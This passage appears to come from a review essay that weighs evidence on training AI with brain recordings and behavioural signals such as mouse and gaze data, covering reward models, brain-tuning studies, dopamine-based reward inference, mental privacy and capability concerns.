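The researchers designed the system for people who cannot easily speak or type, for whom a decoder that is right four times out of five could be valuable. A healthy rater can give her actual answer by pressing a button.

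### Mouse movements and gaze

Long had wondered whether developers could get similar information without recording the brain. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested two cheap sources, mouse movements and eye tracking through an ordinary webcam. They recruited 59 online workers to question chatbots about topics of their choice. In 695 comparisons, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred, much like the rater choosing between answers A and B.

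A reward model (a model trained to score answers as people would) predicted these preferences from the text with only 55% accuracy, probably because both answers were usually competent. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%, but the researchers had chosen the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the test data. Without that step, accuracy was 60.7%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 5 or 6 percentage points.

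Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, especially for long answers that workers had to scroll through. This became clearer when the researchers used the predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers out of 10 before and after training.

| Source of the preferences used in training | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' stated preferences | 0.11 |
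| Reward model using text only | 0.12 |
| Reward model using mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Reward model using mouse without gaze | 0.35 |

The reward model that used both signals was the most accurate, but the one without gaze produced better language models. A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily train a better language model, and a more accurate EEG decoder might not improve training either.

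More surprisingly, predictions from mouse movements worked better than the preferences they were meant to predict. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's predictions having a degree of confidence, which the workers' choices lacked. The training method could use that confidence to give clear preferences more weight. If they are right, this supports Long's idea that a graded signal can teach a model more than a click, although this graded signal didn't require brain recording. However, the evidence comes mostly from an AI judge, and the researchers' check with human judges covered only one language model and 30 prompts.

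The 64% from mouse and gaze cannot be compared directly with the 81% from EEG, because the EEG figure comes from clear-cut cases. Many of Zhang and colleagues' images had obvious faults, whereas Chang and colleagues' workers chose between two plausible answers. None of these studies recorded EEG, gaze and mouse movements from the same raters on the same answers, which researchers would need to do to find out what EEG adds.

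### Where brain data can beat reports

Brain signals may have an advantage when people make judgments too quickly to report them. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to judge the maze program's moves by pressing one key for right moves and another for wrong ones. Among those who responded to at least half of the moves, workers correctly marked 53% of the wrong moves when the program moved every 1.5 seconds, but only 22% when it moved every half second. The EEG decoder identified about 73% of wrong moves at the slower speed.

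The comparison probably favors EEG, since volunteers in a laboratory are likely to pay more attention than anonymous online workers. It also doesn't show how well the decoder would work at the faster speed. Still, it supports using a BCI to follow a rater's reactions sentence by sentence.

The argument for brain data would be stronger if it predicted something that people's reports miss even when they have time to answer. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) reports a possible example. The researchers showed 30 people in an fMRI scanner 36 appeals for documentary films from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Participants decided whether to fund each film, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out with real money, and rated the appeals afterwards. Weeks later, the researchers checked which films had reached their Kickstarter funding targets.

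| Data used | Accuracy for participants' own choices | Accuracy for funding on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (plus choices, for internet funding) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% |

Ratings predicted a participant's own choices far better than brain activity did, and adding brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions. Ratings and choices did no better than chance at predicting which appeals were funded on the internet, while brain activity did slightly better than chance. The predictive signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure involved in anticipating rewards. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that people share their first emotional reaction to an appeal, but then weigh it against considerations that differ from person to person. If so, the first reaction would predict the crowd's behavior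 better than the final choice does.

This could matter for AI training, where a small group of raters often represents millions of users. But the advantage was only about six percentage points on 36 films. The researchers repeated the study with 32 people and another 36 films, and brain activity again predicted funding more accurately than behaviour did (61.1% versus 55.8%). However, 22 of those 36 films failed to reach their targets, so predicting failure every time would also have been 61.1% accurate. Unless the researchers balanced the test data, the replication accuracy is weak evidence. The regressions are more persuasive because they linked activity in the nucleus accumbens to funding in both studies.

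Developers would also struggle to use this signal. The nucleus accumbens is too deep for EEG or fNIRS to measure, so raters would have to lie in a scanner. Crowds may also be attracted to things that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. In the first study, 83% of appeals illustrated with a face reached their targets, compared with 17% of those illustrated with a place. A signal that tracks immediate attraction might well favour answer B, which is charming but evasive.

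## Related proposals and attempts to train models on brain recordings

### The 2023 workshop

Sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours in January 2023 to list ways that neurotechnology might help with alignment, and then ranked them. The organisers' summary, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, groups the ideas into six clusters, two of which resemble Long's alignment aid.

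One of these, using BCIs to extract human knowledge, shares Long's premise that text captures only a small part of what people think and value. A model might search a very large collection of brain recordings for patterns corresponding to values, or learn from recordings that people had labelled with the values involved. The other, using BCIs to create a reward signal, is closer to his approval signals, but on a much larger scale. Cheap devices worn by much of humanity would measure well-being, or an AI would test people's reactions to actions it was considering. The remaining clusters were enhancing people's abilities, studying how people form values, "cyborgism" (combining human and AI thinking) and whole brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings on a computer).

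Participants split into groups, and each group ranked the clusters on one criterion. The approaches they expected to help alignment most tended to rank as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, since participants thought it would be slow and difficult but not especially useful. Nobody joined the cost group, so the organisers quickly ranked the clusters on cost themselves.

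This ranking is very weak evidence. If the participants divided evenly among the other three groups, about five people produced each ranking. With only six clusters, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Ranks also don't show how much the clusters differ. The second most feasible cluster might be almost as likely to work as the first, or a tenth as likely, so nobody can combine the rankings to find the most promising cluster. The trade-off could even be a selection effect, because an approach that was both easy and very useful would probably be in use already.

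A later comment on the summary suggested a more informative experiment. Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI feedback, in which one model rates another's answers. The commenter thought a coarse signal of disgust or fear from many people might be more trustworthy than AI feedback, and that simple EEG or a watch's skin conductance sensor might be enough to collect it. To test this, developers could train one copy of a model on bodily signals and another on AI feedback, then ask new people which copy gives better answers. None of the experiments described above made that comparison.

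### Fine-tuning on brain data

In 2018, before Long's post, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposed training models directly on brain recordings as a middle way between whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. A network would learn to imitate recorded brain activity as well as behaviour, and so acquire some of the brain's ways of representing a problem without anyone having to map the brain's neurons.

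Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) assess this idea in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long roadmap for neuroscientists and funders. They treat it as a form of process supervision, which trains a model to follow the right steps as well as reach the right answer. They expect brain data to be most useful where people struggle to label or explain what they are doing, as in moral judgment, and where a mental state may not match behaviour. For example, a rater might click on answer A because her instructions favour directness, even though B strikes her as kinder. A recording might reveal this conflict, which her click would not show.

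One of their schemes would train a vision or language model's internal activity to match the brain activity of people viewing the same images or listening to the same podcasts. Another would have the model generate hidden "brain tokens", which encode a prediction of the rater's brain activity, and then use them to write its answer. The second scheme improves on the simplest version of Long's idea, in which a model could learn to predict the rater's sentence and her EEG through separate internal computations.

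However, a model may learn to ignore the brain tokens if it can predict the answer well enough without them. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that was supposed to decode language from fMRI. The model tended to ignore the noisy brain signal and rely on predicting text from text. Long's suggestion of giving a model the rater's EEG as an input has the same problem.

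Mineault and colleagues argue that before anyone collects brain data on a large scale, researchers need to show either that it contains information that is impossible to get from behaviour, or that it provides more bits per dollar than behaviour does. To assess the second condition, they compare published decoding rates with a benchmark of 10 bits a second for behaviour.

| Method | Task | Bits a second |
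|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Decoding speech | 13.3 |
| Implanted electrodes | Decoding handwriting | 6.6 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 7.0 |
| EEG | Spelling by looking at flickering symbols | 16.9 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound | Decoding an intended movement | 0.09 |
| fNIRS | Distinguishing three mental states | 0.08 |

They discount the high EEG figure because a response to flickering symbols mainly shows where someone is looking. They consider fMRI good enough for a proof of concept but too expensive to scale up. Their remaining candidates are implanted electrodes, including ECoG, and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves and has so far covered only a tiny volume of brain. They do not include EEG or fNIRS, the devices Long hoped might be enough.

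Most of these rates come from people who were trying to communicate, so the rates may overstate how much a decoder can learn from reactions. Zhang and colleagues' EEG decoder extracted about 0.29 bits every 28 seconds, or 0.01 bits a second, which is a thousandth of the benchmark. Brain data is therefore unlikely to become cheaper than behavioural data soon, so the case for it depends on finding information that behaviour cannot provide.

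The roadmap also recommends recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, because the signals are noisy. A rater who spent two hours a day in a scanner, five days a week, would need ten weeks to reach 100 hours. Mineault and colleagues found evidence that brain and behavioural data could make vision models more robust, but no clear demonstration that this data helps with a problem directly relevant to AI safety.

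Donoso is more optimistic in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposes two methods, "reinforcement learning from human brain" and "chain of thought from human brain", which would reserve scarce recordings for the most valuable steps in training. His most useful suggestion is to record several regions involved in valuation at once with fMRI, so that researchers can control for novelty, effort and salience. This might separate approval from surprise, which the decoders in the Tufts robot experiments could have confused. But it requires a scanner, and Donoso acknowledges that it isn't straightforward to infer a mental process from activity in a particular region.

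### Inferring what the brain rewards

Mineault and colleagues also consider the more ambitious project of working out the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities that its learning reduces or increases. Developers could then give an AI desirable human motivations and leave out others, such as aggression and the desire for power.

One method is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network best matches the brain. The match is usually measured by a brain score, the correlation between recorded brain activity and the activity predicted from a model's internal states. The roadmap finds that brain scores for vision have hardly improved in six years. Brain scores also do a poor job of distinguishing between objectives. In one study the roadmap cites, people who spoke only English listened to English podcasts. A model trained to predict the next word and a model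 trained to translate German into English predicted their brain responses equally well, even though the listeners could not have been translating from German.

Another method uses the brain's dopamine signals. In a standard theory of learning, dopamine neurons report a prediction error δ, the difference between the reward someone expected and what she got:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *V*(*s*) is the total reward she expected in her previous situation, *V*(*s′*) is the total she expects from now on, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Someone who measured δ and knew the other terms could solve for *r*. Suppose the rater expects 5 units of reward from reading an answer. After the first line she expects 4 more, and her dopamine neurons signal an error of +2. With no discounting, the first line gave her a reward of 2 − 4 + 5 = 3.

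The values of *V* are not directly visible, but according to the theory the brain updates them using δ, so a researcher who recorded δ for long enough might be able to reconstruct them. In practice this would be difficult because the neurons are deep in the brain and carry a mixture of signals. Rewards also depend on a person's internal state (water is worth little to someone who has just drunk) and change over a lifetime. If Hayden and Niv are right that people can learn what to do without storing values, *V* may not correspond to anything in the brain.

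Even a correct *r* might describe only simple drives. Learned goals are best understood in songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then fire more when its own singing sounds better than expected. Researchers know much less about how people acquire values such as candour.

The roadmap describes a related programme by Byrnes, who had corrected the neuroscience in Long's post. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which acquires its contents during life and makes up about 96% of the brain, and a small steering subsystem, which supplies innate drives. He considers the adult learning subsystem too complex to decipher directly, and would instead reverse-engineer the drives behind human social and moral intuitions and build versions of them into AI. If he is right, recording an adult rater's reactions is the wrong place to start value learning, although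 it could still provide an approval signal.

Mineault and colleagues call the whole approach promising but challenging. They think it could help guard against AI systems that pursue a narrow goal in ways that harm everyone, but existing methods cannot identify the brain's loss functions uniquely. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour work only on small problems, and there is little data on how innate rewards develop into adult goals.

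### Training on moral judgments

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of training on value-related brain data in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used existing fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral the action was, from 1 to 4. They fine-tuned small language models to predict this brain activity, to answer ETHICS benchmark questions about whether everyday actions are wrong, or both. They then measured brain scores on held-out recordings and accuracy on new moral questions.

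| Model | Brain score before fine-tuning | After ETHICS only | After ETHICS and fMRI | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | Not reported | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Adding fMRI made no reliable difference to either measure. The brain scores had standard deviations of around 0.1, far larger than any of the changes. Accuracy varied so much between training runs that a gain of 2 or 3 percentage points means little. DeBERTa's apparent loss of 11 points may also mean little, since only three of its runs used ETHICS alone. Brain scores were no better in regions associated with moral reasoning than in visual regions, which the researchers included as a control.

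The training failed to make the models more brain-like, so this null result leaves open whether a more brain-like model would be better at moral questions. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there was too little data, and Karpov and colleagues also call for more. The models were also small, with at most 864 million parameters.

A higher brain score would not have shown that the model thinks like a person either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines claims about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, and finds that a model without that training can approximate similar brain patterns. It argues that a correlation between a model's internal activity and the brain's does not show that they work in the same way. To test Long's hope of training a model to think like a person, researchers would need to look for human-like behaviour in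 unfamiliar cases, such as whether the model still recognises evasiveness in a short answer.

### Brain-tuning language models

Training on brain data has worked better for language. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three kinds of speech model to predict fMRI recordings of eight people, each listening to 6.4 hours of stories. Two of the three then matched new recordings from the brain's language regions about 30% better than before, and all three improved at tasks such as recognising speech and identifying types of sentence. Models trained on shuffled recordings did not improve, which is good evidence that the brain data itself mattered.

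But the listeners weren't judging anything. Their recordings could help a model work out what a storyteller meant, which is different from what the listeners thought of it. A model that understands the manager's question perfectly can still give him the charming, evasive answer. The only task that involved feelings was recognising emotion in speech, which depends mostly on tone of voice. One kind of model improved slightly on that task, and the other two got slightly worse.

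These gains may also have been possible without expensive brain recordings. When Moussa and colleagues trained the speech models to match the internal activity of text models instead, performance improved on the same two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. The speech models were weak at meaning, and brain recordings were one of several possible training targets that could improve this.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, extended this work to text models, including Llama-3.2-1B, about ten times the size of the speech models. They trained some models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text, then compared them with controls on more than 200 language tests. The BERT and Llama models trained this way did significantly worse overall, but the results for GPT-2 were inconclusive. This suggests that the information that makes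 a model resemble the brain overlaps with the information it needs for language.

They also trained models to predict brain activity well, and these brain-tuned models beat the controls in every setting. However, the controls had gone through a procedure designed to remove information, using shuffled recordings, while the brain-tuned models had not. The fairer comparison is with the original models, which the brain-tuned models beat in most settings. The tests covered grammar, meaning and reasoning, so this larger study provides no evidence about values either.

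### Continuous feedback and mental privacy

The neuroscientist Thorsten Zander has argued for a different source of data, people's reactions during ordinary tasks. In a 2011 paper with Christian Kothe, he described "passive" BCIs, which use brain activity that people produce without trying to control anything. People constantly evaluate what a machine does as they work with it, and a passive BCI could let the machine adapt to those evaluations without their having to stop and give it instructions. Zander has a commercial interest in this argument because he founded Zander Labs, which develops such devices.

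His best-known demonstration, published with colleagues in 2016, resembles the error-signal experiments described above. People watched a cursor move around a grid while a decoder used their EEG to estimate whether each move suited them. The cursor gradually began moving toward the target, although the participants didn't know they were influencing it. The researchers could train the decoder because they knew where the target was, but a manager's delicate question has no known right answer to train on.

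The demonstration also shows why continuous recording threatens mental privacy. People who can steer a cursor without knowing it can also reveal an opinion that way. In a 2020 paper, Zander, Laurens Krol and Pim Haselager raised concerns about privacy and consent in "cognitive probing", in which a system deliberately does something to learn from the user's brain response. An AI that tested people's reactions to hypothetical actions, as imagined at the workshop, would probe them constantly.

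*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that treating brain data as a general resource for training AI will probably strengthen incentives to collect it outside clinics and laboratories. Agreeing to a recording is also riskier than agreeing to a questionnaire, because future discoveries could extract new signals from existing datasets. Donoso counts this as an advantage, but it means that a recording a rater made to share her approval might later reveal something she never agreed to share. He also notes that brain data is distinctively individual, which would make it hard to anonymise.

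One reply is that brain data could help alignment without being collected from large numbers of people. Mineault and colleagues want long recordings from a few people, who could be well-paid volunteers with a right to have their data deleted. A decoder for approval signals could run on the rater's device and send developers only a score. This way of protecting privacy is less useful for training a model to think as people do, because the model has to learn from the recordings. It also does not address the workshop's proposal to measure well-being across humanity.

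### Faster AI capabilities

Brain data might also make AI more capable without making it safer. The workshop summary suggests that a technology that increases capabilities more than alignment should perhaps not count as an alignment approach. So far the clearest gains from training on brain recordings have been in language skills, which are capabilities. Donoso presents brain data mainly as a way to overcome the limitations of current models and discusses what it could mean for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

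Workshop participants replied that researchers could keep sensitive technology confidential. But according to the workshop's summary, this may be impossible if other companies develop the same technology in parallel, or if investors expect access in return for funding it. Confidentiality would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a decoder measures what its developers think it does.

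A better reply is that brain data is unlikely to speed up AI much. The gains so far have been in models with around a billion parameters or fewer, and text models could supply some of the same benefits more cheaply, so developers who wanted a more capable model would have little reason to put people in scanners. This reply is weaker for Long's hope of training models to think as people do, because recordings rich enough for that would probably improve capabilities too. Approval signals carry less of this risk because they mainly affect which of its possible answers a model gives, although a model that gives better answers is also a more useful product.
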